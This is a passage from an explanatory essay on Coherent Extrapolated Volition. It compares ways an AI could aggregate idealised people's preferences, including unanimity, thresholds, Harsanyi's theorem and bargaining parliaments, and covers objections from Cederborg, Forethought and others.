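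Arbital also acknowledges that every reasonable definition might fail, and that the designers would then need an entirely different idea of what it means to help people. So it treats the proposal as refutable, though it never says how many failures would be enough. It warns that a dozen attempts would suggest something was extremely wrong with the designers' method. The attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

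A calculation supports this warning. Suppose that people don't in fact agree, and that each definition has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding that they do. The chance that at least one of *n* definitions finds agreement is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each definition of agreement has an independent 5 per cent chance of showing agreement where there is none, the chance that at least one will do so is 14 per cent for three definitions and 46 per cent for twelve. Designers could test whether people agree if they listed their definitions in advance and said what result they would count as failure. If they could keep adding definitions, they would probably find agreement eventually, whether or not it existed.

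Arbital doubts that a large group of people could be impossible to help. Even if the calculation failed everywhere, the AI could give hungry people pizza with toppings they like now. This would help them, but by satisfying their present wishes rather than their extrapolated ones. At most, the AI would need to extrapolate as far as a helper does in deciding not to bring someone poisoned orange juice, which is no harder than telling Fred which box holds the diamond.

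### Comparing criteria

The example of Ana, Ben and Chen shows how much the result depends on the criterion for agreement. These three agents rated four futures from 0 to 100: P (Earth preserved), Q (many communities), R (one remade civilisation) and S (extinction). P had the highest total.

| Criterion | Result | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared first choice | Nothing | Each agent's favourite |
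| Unanimous ranking | P, Q and R are each better than S | Each agent's ranking |
| Majority in every pair | P | Each agent's ranking |
| Everyone rates it at least 50 | Q | Each agent's rating, and a level that is good enough for everyone |
| Highest total | P | Ratings whose differences are comparable between people |

Ana and Chen both put P first, but Ben puts R first, so the three have no shared first choice. A longer list of options would make a shared first choice less likely. With a hundred versions of P to choose from, even Ana and Chen might pick different ones.

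A unanimous ranking puts x above y only if every agent does. Writing vᵢ(x) for agent i's rating of x, the condition is

vᵢ(x) > vᵢ(y) for every i.

The four futures form six pairs, and the three agents agree about the three pairs that include extinction. An AI using this criterion would learn to avoid S but would learn nothing about how to choose among the other three. The criterion doesn't require comparing one agent's numbers with another's, so multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten would leave the result unchanged.

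There can be more agreement if the criterion also covers gambles. Ana, Ben and Chen rate Q at 70, 65 and 60, and they rate a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of P and a 60 per cent chance of R at 52, 64 and 58, so all three prefer Q to that gamble. They don't all prefer Q to an even chance of P or R, because Chen rates that gamble at 65. The agents can therefore agree that some gambles between P and R are worse than the compromise Q, even though they disagree about which future is best.

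A minimum rating accepts a future only if nobody rates it below some threshold t:

vᵢ(x) ≥ t for every i.

With t at 50, P fails because Ben gives it 10, and R fails because Ana gives it 20. Arbital gives similar advice for someone who can bring only one kind of juice for two people. He should look for a safe kind that they both like. If there isn't one, he should choose a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide whose taste to favour.

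The designers have to choose the threshold. No future passes if it is above 60, and only Q passes if it is above 20 but no higher than 60. R also passes at 20 or below, and P at 10 or below. Here the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 50, but with other ratings it might.

This criterion still compares people, even though it doesn't add one person's gains to another's losses. The system treats 50 as good enough for both Ana and Ben, but Ana might find such a future pleasant while Ben might find it barely tolerable.

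The threshold also depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose the designers add T, in which everyone suffers terrible torture, and each agent thinks T is as far below extinction as their favourite future is above it. T now gets 0, so each of the old ratings r becomes

50 + r/2.

Ben's rating of P rises from 10 to 55, Ana's rating of R rises from 20 to 60, and extinction's rating rises from 0 to 50. All four original futures now pass, including extinction, though nobody has changed their mind about them. Designers could avoid this by tying the threshold to a particular future instead of a number. For example, they could require everyone to prefer a future to the world as it is now.

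### Requiring a stable answer

These criteria all assume that each agent has one set of ratings. If the ratings vary with the path, the designers could require the same answer on most paths, such as 95 per cent of them.

The designers would have to define partial agreement carefully. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each accept Q, by rating it at 50 or more, on 95 per cent of their own paths. If their paths are independent, all three accept Q together only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). A thousand such people would almost never all accept it together. Requiring each person to accept Q on most paths is therefore much less demanding than requiring everyone to accept it at once on most paths. A system that extrapolates people separately could use the easier requirement. If a system extrapolates them together, each run gives a joint result, and the designers would have to decide whether a few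 dissenters in every run matter.

They would also have to decide how much each path counts. An education by propagandists is a possible path, but few people would want it to count as much as an education by honest teachers.

Another test is whether the answer changes after further reflection. The AI could reach a result, let the agents think for longer, and check again, but one short check isn't enough. Under the splitting rule, which pushes Ann further towards whichever side she already leans, her weight on tradition falls by only 0.0025 in the first round if she starts at 0.49. An AI that treated her view as settled when it changed by less than 0.01 would stop there, though her weight would later fall almost to zero. Under the rule that makes her alternate between two views, checking after two more rounds would find no change. The AI should therefore check after several lengths of time,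 as well as varying the path.

These tests require many more simulations, but they require comparisons between people only if the criterion they check does. They are easier to pass when applied to the group's verdict rather than to the ratings. For example, Ana's rating of Q could drift between 55 and 90 forever without changing whether she accepts Q. So a person whose preferences never fully settle can still give a stable answer to a simple enough question.

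### Trivial agreement and overridden dissenters

A participant in *CEV-tropes* pointed out that a group that has to decide unanimously approves very little, so CEV might produce only a "very trivial common denominator", such as that people should live good lives. Those who replied asked how much of this comes from real differences in values and how much from the clumsy way people communicate, and suggested that a workable system should compare people's concepts instead of their words. This could reveal hidden agreement, but it could also show that some agreement was only apparent, since two people who both praise freedom may want very different things.

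A better reply is that agreement about avoiding disasters matters even if it settles few questions. Suppose that without the AI there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and P, Q and R are otherwise equally likely. Removing the risk of extinction would raise the expected rating by about 13 for Ana and Chen and by about 12 for Ben. Choosing Q instead of leaving the three futures to chance would then raise it by only about 7 more for Ana and Ben, and would lower it by about 3 for Chen. If the risk of extinction were 5 per cent, Ana and Ben would gain more from choosing Q than from removing the risk, so the value of a minimal agreement depends on how likely disaster is without it.

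Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" without deciding its future. He had in mind something like an AI that looks for an option that is good enough across the range of what people might want, rather than the best one.

Strict unanimity might prevent even first aid. Some people say they want humanity to go extinct, often to protect the environment or to end suffering. Learning more might change many of their minds, but if only one person in a million still wanted extinction, that would be about 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. In the table, a single agent who put S first would remove all the agreement in the unanimous ranking. People may also disagree about how to prevent a disaster. For example, some might think a future in which constant surveillance keeps everyone alive is worse than taking the risk.

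A usable criterion probably has to override somebody. Arbital's standard is only what *most* people would predictably want once extrapolated. But looser criteria can override far more than a few unusual people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a LessWrong essay, gives the example of the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires choosing any option that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and mildly preferred that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, an AI following the criterion would have to do it, because the criterion ignores how strongly people hold their preferences.

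The majority in this example is invented, but the result follows from the criterion. The essay points out that such a majority in an ordinary democracy would have reason to back down, because persecuting half the population could start a civil war. A powerful enough AI could remove that risk, so experience with elections is a poor guide to how safe majority rule would be. In a milder case from the table, P beats each of the other futures by at least two votes to one, although Ben thinks it barely better than extinction.

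Yudkowsky's original rules would protect the 49 per cent, whose strong, clear opposition would easily outweigh a mild preference. Arbital applies the same reasoning to animals. Few extrapolated people would gain much from hurting them, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But the same power would let a small group block something that everyone else badly needed. Minimum ratings give individuals even more power. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* also describes a man who gives one option the highest possible rating and all others the lowest. With a threshold of 50, he could veto everything except his favourite.

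Strong feelings don't protect a minority if the majority feels strongly too. Arbital describes a case in which 90 per cent of extrapolated people want to own and hurt artificial people, and would gain so much from it that they outweigh everyone who objects. Its suggested safeguard lets extrapolated versions of the people who helped build the AI accept or reject the overall result, but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had the power to. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely. This would prevent the cruelty only if the contributors objected to it, and it would give them a veto that nobody else had.

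In the discussion below the LessWrong essay, its author proposes a different protection, that each person should have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern them. The author considers this necessary for basic safety, though far from sufficient. It would give the 49 per cent a say in whether the AI took up the majority's wish to hurt them. It is harder to apply to Ana and Ben, because Ana's wish for an Earth that stays much as it is would limit what Ben could do with his life, though she may not be thinking of him at all.

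## The view that agreement has to be made by averaging or bargaining

Ana wants Earth to stay much as it is, and Ben wants a single civilisation remade by technology. More knowledge and more time to think might not change either mind. On one view, the AI's designers should expect such differences to last and settle them by a procedure that both could accept as fair. The procedure could add up everyone's utilities, as Armstrong's model does, or have the idealised agents bargain.

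### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). For an AI that acts on behalf of a group, his assumptions are:

- Each person's preferences meet the four conditions for having a utility function.
- The AI's own preferences also meet them.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the AI. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls this condition "Ex-Ante Pareto". It applies before anyone knows how the gambles will turn out.

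It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of everyone's, plus a constant:

W(x) = a₁ · u₁(x) + a₂ · u₂(x) + … + aₙ · uₙ(x) + b.

An AI that uses a different rule can choose something that everyone thinks is worse. Suppose it judges each future by the lower of Ana's and Ben's ratings. Future X is worth 100 to Ana and 0 to Ben, Y is worth 0 to Ana and 100 to Ben, and Z is worth 40 to each. The AI scores X and Y at 0 and Z at 40, so it chooses Z over a coin toss between X and Y. But the toss is worth 50 to each of them, so both would prefer it to Z.

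The general proof uses the same idea. If two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, the AI must be indifferent between them, so the score it gives a gamble can depend only on each person's expected utility. A person's expected utility from a gamble between two futures is the average of their utilities for those futures, weighted by probability, and the AI's score must be the same kind of average. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, meets this condition for every gamble.

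The LessWrong essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that people who dislike adding utilities should learn to accept it. They could instead reject the second assumption. Suppose the AI first works out what each gamble is worth to Ana and to Ben, then ranks gambles by the lower figure. It prefers the coin toss to Z. It also prefers the toss to getting either X or Y for certain, which violates the independence condition because it is indifferent between X and Y. Many people would agree with the AI, because the toss gives Ana and Ben an equal chance.

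The theorem also does not determine the weights. With equal weights, Ana, Ben and Chen's ratings give P (Earth preserved) the highest total. If Ben's ratings count double, Q (many communities) wins with 260, against 250 for R (one remade civilisation) and 220 for P. If Ben's ratings count triple, R wins with 350. Even an AI that gave Ana all the weight would satisfy the assumptions.

Harsanyi thought that the more people knew about the individuals concerned, the less the weights would depend on value judgements. The philosopher John Broome suggested that when we judge that a benefit to Ben counts for more than a benefit to Ana, we are already judging it to be the greater benefit. His suggestion may help someone who can make such judgements, but an AI would still need a way to make them.

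The economist Amartya Sen and others objected to using the result as an argument for utilitarianism, as Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. A comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises their objection, which is that the numbers describe choices between gambles and Harsanyi did not show that they measure well-being. Someone who hates risk may give a middling future 90 instead of 60 without being any happier in it. The objection matters less for CEV, which combines what people want rather than how well their lives go.

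A system that knew only the order in which people ranked the futures would face a harder problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: the group prefers x to y whenever everyone does, its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking always decides. Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle. Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) gives an example in which three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Utilities on a shared scale avoid the problem because they also show how strongly each person prefers one option to another. For this reason, one commenter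 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong discussion, thought Harsanyi's theorem more relevant to CEV than Arrow's.

### Bargaining in an imaginary parliament

In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a bargaining procedure for someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she finds it. The delegates trade support on different issues and then vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives egoism a 90 per cent chance and utilitarianism 10 per cent, she lives mostly for herself. But the utilitarian delegates use their limited influence on what matters most to them, so she might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

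Arbital applies this model to CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. Suppose two equal groups disagree about animal welfare and city layout. The first group values winning on animals at 9 and winning on cities at 1, and the second group's values are the reverse. If a coin toss settles each issue, each group can expect a total of 5. If each group gives way on the issue it cares less about, both get 9.

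Under majority voting, a group with 51 per cent of the votes would have no need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes had a 30 per cent chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord argue that acting on this assumption gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities.

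If Ana, Ben and Chen all vote for their favourites, P gets two votes and R gets one. The delegates treat this as a two-thirds chance of P and a one-third chance of R, which is worth 73 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 77 to Chen. Ana and Ben do better if they both vote for Q while Chen votes for P, because that lottery is worth 80 to Ana and 47 to Ben. So Q wins by two votes to one, although adding the ratings and ordinary majority voting both select P.

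Ben, who thinks P barely better than extinction, does much better this way. But Ana gave up an outcome she rated at 100 for one she rated at 70, only because her delegate did not know that P had already won. Newberry and Ord call the pretence a deception that real delegates would see through, but say that imaginary delegates can be ignorant of it. This is a harder problem for CEV, whose idealised agents are supposed to know everything the AI knows. The designers could make the delegates ignore the real rule, but Ana might then ask why she should accept a bargain she would have refused with full information.

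The parliament avoids the need to compare how strongly different people feel, because each person has one delegate however high they think the stakes are. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can still keep returning to the same options, as in the example with three equal groups. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote on everything would prevent this, but would be too complex for a person to work through. An AI might be able to do it.

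### Cederborg's objection

The lottery protects minorities, but it also gives some of them enormous power. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else deserves eternal torture. If negotiations fail, their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise. The other delegates must act as if this vote had a real chance of deciding the outcome, so in effect they bargain from a baseline in which one random person becomes dictator.

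Suppose the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population. Everyone else would create a good outcome, worth 1 to them, while the fanatics would create a hell 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. Without a deal, the others expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

A future in which the fanatics control everything but hurt nobody is worth 0 to the others. The others therefore gain by giving up everything in exchange for not being harmed.

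If a fraction p of people are fanatics, this happens whenever hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as the good outcome is good. The threshold is 99 if 1 per cent of people are fanatics, and 999,999 if one person in a million is. The problem can arise without eternal torture or a large population. A commenter gave the example of five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. The same problem occurs there if spanking is more than 4 times as bad as cake is good.

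The others may have to accept an outcome worse than surrender. If hell is 1,000 times as bad as the good outcome is good, their expected value without a deal is −9.01, so they would agree to a guaranteed punishment that they value at −9. The fanatics would also agree if they preferred a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one. Cederborg argues that the only limit on this lesser punishment is that the AI must be able to imagine something far worse.

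Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator". He also wrote that anyone who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg points out that nobody had noticed the problem for over a decade. Telling the delegates that the majority wins would remove the fanatics' threat, but then even a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

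### Other baselines

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain that it matters so much because nobody will accept a deal worse for them than no deal, and a party with little to gain from agreement can hold out for more. Real negotiators can find out what will happen if talks fail, but in an imaginary negotiation somebody has to choose the disagreement point.

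Three possible baselines give Ana, Ben and Chen quite different results. The last assumes, as before, that without the AI there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction and P, Q and R are otherwise equally likely.

| If they fail to agree | Ana | Ben | Chen | Futures that all three prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets their worst future | 0 | 0 | 0 | P, Q and R |
| One random agent decides | 73 | 40 | 77 | None |
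| Nobody launches the AI | 51 | 47 | 51 | Q |

In the first case they still have to choose among three futures. The mathematician John Nash's solution is to pick the one with the highest product of everyone's gains over the baseline. The products are 100,000 for P, 273,000 for Q and 60,000 for R, so Q wins. Multiplying all of Ben's ratings by ten would multiply every product by ten and Q would still win, so Nash's solution doesn't require a shared scale. In the second case no single future is better for everyone than letting one of them decide at random, but a gamble can be. For example, all three prefer a 4/9 chance of P and a 5/9 chance of Q.

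Using everyone's worst future as the baseline for bargaining does not remove the fanatics' power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of Nash's solution that gives the parties unequal weights. They prove that when two parties have only two options, and gambles between them, this baseline leads to exactly the lottery in which a randomly chosen party decides. If the fanatics have 1 per cent of the weight and the options are the good outcome and hell, the expected value for the others is again −0.01.

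Another possibility is to give everyone a share of the world's resources to use as they wish. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar way of donating to charity, in which a donor spends a share of the money according to each moral theory. But if a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, fanatics with 1 per cent of the resources could do more harm than everyone else could do good, so the shares would have to come with a rule against hurting people.

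Using the world without the AI as the baseline weakens the threat, because the fanatics could not build their hell by themselves, but it also preserves existing inequalities. A billionaire who is content with the world can demand a lot because he needs little from an agreement, while a starving person will accept almost anything. A commenter on Arbital imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying to treat people decently. He could divide all resources equally or leave everyone with what they have, and people would justifiably object to either.

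Cederborg would change which preferences count, not the baseline. The AI would ignore a preference about a particular person, Steve, unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to torture Steve would then be excluded before bargaining begins. Cederborg thinks that an AI with this rule would no longer be a version of CEV, since it would not simply do what the group wanted. A defender could answer that CEV was always meant to help people, and that the rule only makes explicit whom it is meant to help.

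### A cruel majority

Cederborg's rule protects only the people whom the AI consults. It would not cover the victims in Arbital's example of a 90 per cent majority who want to own and hurt artificial people, because the AI has yet to create those victims. Arbital proposes consulting only living humans, partly because this is a simple line that includes everyone now involved in politics. It adds that the extrapolated humans can decide to include others, but the majority in this example does not want to include the people it would hurt.

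Arbital's remedy is the three-stage check by extrapolated versions of the AI's contributors, who can reject the first result and then a second attempt that leaves out people's disregard for others. Their votes are weighted in proportion to their contributions. Arbital tries to keep strategy out of the process by extrapolating everyone else without any worry about the check. The contributors are supposed to ask only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so their thinking excludes any hope that the second attempt, or a redesigned AI, would suit them better.

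Asking extrapolated contributors reduces the danger that real people would inspect the result and reject it because it conflicts with their present values. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV system, look at the future it has chosen, and might override it because they are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look, they might miss a fault that turns the world into paperclips. Another suggestion is to let one person look and say only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room rigged to explode if the answer is "stop", so that no other information gets out.

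The contributor check could be criticised for giving up impartiality. Arbital's case for CEV was that nobody could justify to everyone else an AI that followed only their own wishes. Under the check, only the contributors have a veto. Alice, who had no part in the project, would have none even if she found the result as horrible as they would.

Arbital answers that the usual reasons for deferring to everyone fail in this case. Fairness to the majority conflicts with fairness to their victims, and the majority did not support the project. If Alice complains that the second attempt leaves out the part of her that would have disregarded others, the contributors can reply that by her own standard they may disregard her. The contributors also claim a right not to have their own power used against them.

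These replies give the contributors a reason to refuse to run the AI, but they do not make the check impartial. The check also relies on the contributors being kinder than everyone else. If they were a random sample of a population in which 90 per cent were cruel, most of them would probably approve of cruelty. The designers would have to assume that they were unusually good people, which is a dangerous assumption for anyone with that much power.

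Equal weights are open to dispute too. The same commenter on Arbital lists people who would reject them: a rich woman who wants weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist who wants to count the dead, and a mother of many who wants to count future generations. He adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. This would favour AI researchers, investors and regulators, who would lose influence under equal weights. A procedure that prevents conflict may therefore not treat everyone equally.

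### How far trade could replace convergence

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* essay series, examines whether humanity could reach a nearly ideal future without widespread moral agreement. Following an earlier essay in the series, it assumes that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. Convergence alone would lead to such a future only if most people with power arrived at the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

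According to the essay, people's present agreement about health, wealth and freedom gives little reason for confidence that their idealised versions would agree. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want them for different reasons. For example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both support better medicine. With enough technology, the first might aim for constant bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second might consider a poor life. Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also haven't reflected for long, and views that are close now may move far apart with much more reflection.

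Forethought's main argument has two cases. If moral truth exists independently of what people want, it will probably strike most of them as strange, and they may not follow it even after learning it. If it doesn't, people's views depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect, and they would agree only if these led them to the same answer on a great many details. Two people might both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain produce the most happiness. Forethought therefore doubts the common position that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Anything in the world that leads minds to one morality should lead aliens to it too, and without such a thing, shared human nature is too imprecise to make humans converge.

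This is a serious objection to the hope that human nature will produce one detailed view of the best future. It is a much weaker objection to CEV's more modest aims, because people can agree to prevent extinction without agreeing on which experiences are best. The first half of the argument also applies less directly to CEV, because the AI acts on the idealised agents' wishes without waiting for real people to adopt them. But Forethought suspects that many people would regard their idealised selves as undesirably alien, which would give them a reason to oppose the AI.

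Trade is more promising, according to the essay. In its example, most people want an attractive version of ordinary life, and a minority want as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources, as when one that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Very capable AI would help find and enforce such deals.

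Forethought thinks trade would achieve little between groups that each want every available galaxy for a different purpose. For example, two groups might both care most about worship but worship different gods. If each controls half the resources and no use of them satisfies both, each gets half of what it could have had, and they have nothing to trade. The result then depends mostly on how many resources each group controlled beforehand.

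Greater wealth may not make people more generous either. The essay estimates that billionaires together own about $16 trillion. At a return of 5 per cent, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. The essay treats this as weak evidence, since nobody has had the wealth that advanced AI might produce.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. As in Cederborg's example, the danger is greatest when doing harm takes fewer resources than doing good. Even if nobody carried out the threats because the victims gave in, the people with the best values could lose most of what they had. Forethought is not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented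 threats. It also warns that a small ruling group might include nobody with the right values, and that a majority might ban what a minority valued most.

Forethought concludes that widespread convergence is unlikely, and that partial convergence combined with trade is more promising, though far from safe. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the work, had once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. These arguments raised his estimate to around 10 per cent, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, and they average over all futures in which humanity survives, including those without any successful compromise.

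### Critics who reject a single shared goal

Averaging and bargaining both produce one goal for the AI to pursue on everyone's behalf. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. A good assistant, like a good doctor or lawyer, can serve people with very different values without first combining those values.

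A defender of extrapolation could accept the point about assistants but ask what standards would apply to a system powerful enough to choose between P and R. No system has that role yet, and people negotiating over it would still need to know what happens if they fail to agree. They might also make the kind of mistake that extrapolation is meant to correct, as Fred did when he asked for the wrong box.

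In 2024, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues proposed a "theory of appropriateness", which holds that people mostly decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like theirs. The answer differs between a family dinner and an office, and between communities. People maintain these norms by approving of some behaviour and punishing the rest. On this view, an AI should likewise learn what is appropriate in each setting, and it does not need to find agreement about values, because societies often hold together without it.

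One answer uses Yudkowsky's example of segregated buses. Segregation was the accepted norm in many places, and an AI that had learned to fit in there would have helped maintain it. Leibo and his colleagues could reply that norms change and the AI should change with them. But the people who ended segregation had to violate the norm first, and a defender of CEV would want the AI to be able to tell that they were right.

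*Position* (2026) would rely on fixed, checkable requirements such as accuracy and honesty. A defender of CEV could accept these as limits on how an AI behaves, but they don't determine what it should do with its power, because an accurate and honest AI could bring about P, Q or R.

The two sides may have little reason to disagree about the AI systems that people are likely to build first. Arbital itself says that CEV is far too difficult to be a project's first target, and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. Such an AI could follow negotiated standards and be honest without anyone having to extrapolate humanity's wishes.

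## Which futures the agents should judge

Ana, Ben and Chen have so far judged four futures: P (Earth preserved), Q (many self-governing communities), R (one civilisation remade by technology) and S (extinction). A real system would need its own list, and nobody has a good rule for making one.

How much the three agents agree depends on which futures are on the list. They would agree completely if it held only Q and S, but a list of only P, R and S would offer no compromise, and no future that all three rated at 50 or more. So a prediction about whether idealised people will converge needs to specify which futures they will be comparing. CEV's defenders usually mention paperclips or extinction, while Forethought asked whether people would agree on the details of the best possible society, so their conclusions could both be right.

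### Futures and paths

The designers have to choose both the paths through which they extrapolate people and the futures that the resulting agents judge. Let u(i, p, x) be the rating that person i gives to future x after path p. Changing the path can change whether Ana thinks P is better than Q, while changing the list of futures doesn't change her view but can still change what the group chooses. The same event can appear in both a path and a future. A simulated Ana might live through a war as part of her education and also have to judge a future that contains a war.

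According to Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, her system already gives more weight to the likelier ways a person might develop. These weights determine how much each version of Ana counts, but not which futures she should judge or how much each should count. A very likely version of her might care most about a very unlikely future.

If the group's choice varies with the list while everyone's preferences stay fixed, more education for the agents will not help.

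### Likely futures or possible ones

The designers could list the futures that are likely to happen, or all those that the laws of physics allow. A list of likely futures may leave out the best ones. Someone drawing up such a list in 1700 would not have included a world with antibiotics. A list of all physically possible futures would consist mostly of lifeless ones, because nearly all arrangements of matter contain nothing alive. The designers therefore need to weight the futures they list, rather than count each one equally.

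Weights affect the result when the system uses averages to put people on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines several such scales, mainly for comparing moral theories, though its arguments are meant to apply to people too. One scale gives everyone the same gap between their best and worst ratings, as in the table of Ana, Ben and Chen. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that this was uniquely fair, since other rules treat people just as symmetrically. The paper tentatively argues for equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's ratings from their mean.

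It also distinguishes *narrow* scales, which use only the options now available, from *broad* ones, which use every set of options the decision-maker might face. Narrow scales can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. For example, if the scale runs from worst to best and there are only two options, everyone gives 100 to one and 0 to the other. Adding the ratings then amounts to counting votes, and three equal groups can produce this cycle. A broad scale avoids the problem by weighting each set of options by the prior probability of facing it, but nobody knows those probabilities for the long-term future of humanity.

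*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on some of the same research, takes the options to be the *policies* an agent could follow, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation. It suggests that simpler policies might get more weight. A commenter objected that scaling by best and worst would let far-fetched possibilities determine ordinary decisions. The reply was that the scale uses the worst result a policy would produce on average, not the worst possible outcome. This is a good answer for a weak AI, but a very powerful one might have a policy that would reliably produce almost anything, however terrible.

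The commenter instead proposed giving an extra dollar the same value for everyone, then noticed a flaw. Someone with very little gains a lot from a dollar. If that large gain counts as one unit, everything else she wants gets less weight, so the AI gives her less. An extra dollar then matters even more to her, and her other wants lose more weight.

### The AI's effect on its own list

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to check whether anything people do now threatens something they will later value. But CEV's own output would be one of the main influences on that future. He called this an "order-of-evaluation problem" and said he was still working on how to keep it from recursing infinitely. Arbital gives a similar reason for not simply asking an AI what people will think in a thousand years: the answer depends partly on what the AI does in the meantime.

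Suppose an AI lists the futures that are likely given what it expects to do. If it expects to deflect dangerous asteroids, the list contains no asteroid strikes, and the agents see no need for it to deflect any. If it expects to leave asteroids alone, the list contains strikes, and the agents ask it to deflect them. Let F(a) be the list of likely futures if the AI does a, and let C(F) be what the agents ask for when they see list F. A consistent plan has to satisfy

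a = C(F(a)),

and here no plan does. In other cases several might. If the AI expects to build a version of R, the likely futures are all versions of R, and the agents choose the best of those. If it expects to preserve Earth, they choose the best version of P.

Yudkowsky discussed the related question of who should judge what wisdom is. He wrote that an evaluation can't depend on its own result, but can proceed in rounds until the answer stops changing. This method would not settle the asteroid case, because the answer would alternate forever.

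A better approach is to list what would happen under each policy the AI might follow. The agents can then compare, for example, a world in which the AI deflects asteroids with one in which it doesn't, and the AI need not predict its own choice. This works well for a single decision, but less well for policies that leave some decisions until later, as Yudkowsky wanted where humanity has not yet made up its mind. To rate "protect everyone for a century and then ask again", the agents need to know what the next answer would be, which will depend on the policies and outcomes listed at that point.

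### What counts as one future

R is a label for a huge number of more detailed futures. Ana's rating of 20 might be the average of 40 for a gentle version and 0 for a harsh one. If the AI could choose the gentle version, 20 would be the wrong number to use.

The number of labels also matters because merging two outcomes can change the group's compromise, as one of Ku's commenters noticed. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku describes her welfare function as something like a centre of gravity between people's utility functions, and merging outcomes changes the distances between their rankings.

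For example, suppose each agent gives a future one point for every future they rank below it. With the original four futures, P gets 7 points, Q gets 6 and R gets 5. Now suppose the designers list three versions of Q that differ only in the colour of the communities' flags, and everyone slightly prefers the same colour. Ana and Chen now rank five futures below P, while Ben still ranks only one below it, so P gets 11. All three agents rank four futures below their preferred version of Q, so it gets 12 and wins. If the designers decide that flags don't matter and merge the three versions, P wins again.

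Ratings on a common scale can have the same fault. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* leans towards a scale that makes the gap between average and best results the same for everyone, because the average is what a random policy would achieve and the best is what the AI could achieve. On that scale, P has the highest total of the original four. But if the designers list R ten times, with trivial differences, Ben's average rises from about 44 to 83. The gap between his average and his best shrinks to less than a third, so each of his points counts for more than three times as much, and R wins. According to the essay, copies don't affect a scale based on best and worst results, but even an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of light from a distant star, could affect one based on variance.

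The designers could make ten copies share the weight of one future. But they would first have to decide which futures count as copies, and the agents may disagree about that. Two versions of R with different religions could seem almost the same to Ben and completely different to a believer. The argument that people agree more when futures are described abstractly has the same weakness, since someone has to choose which differences to ignore.

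### People who do not exist yet

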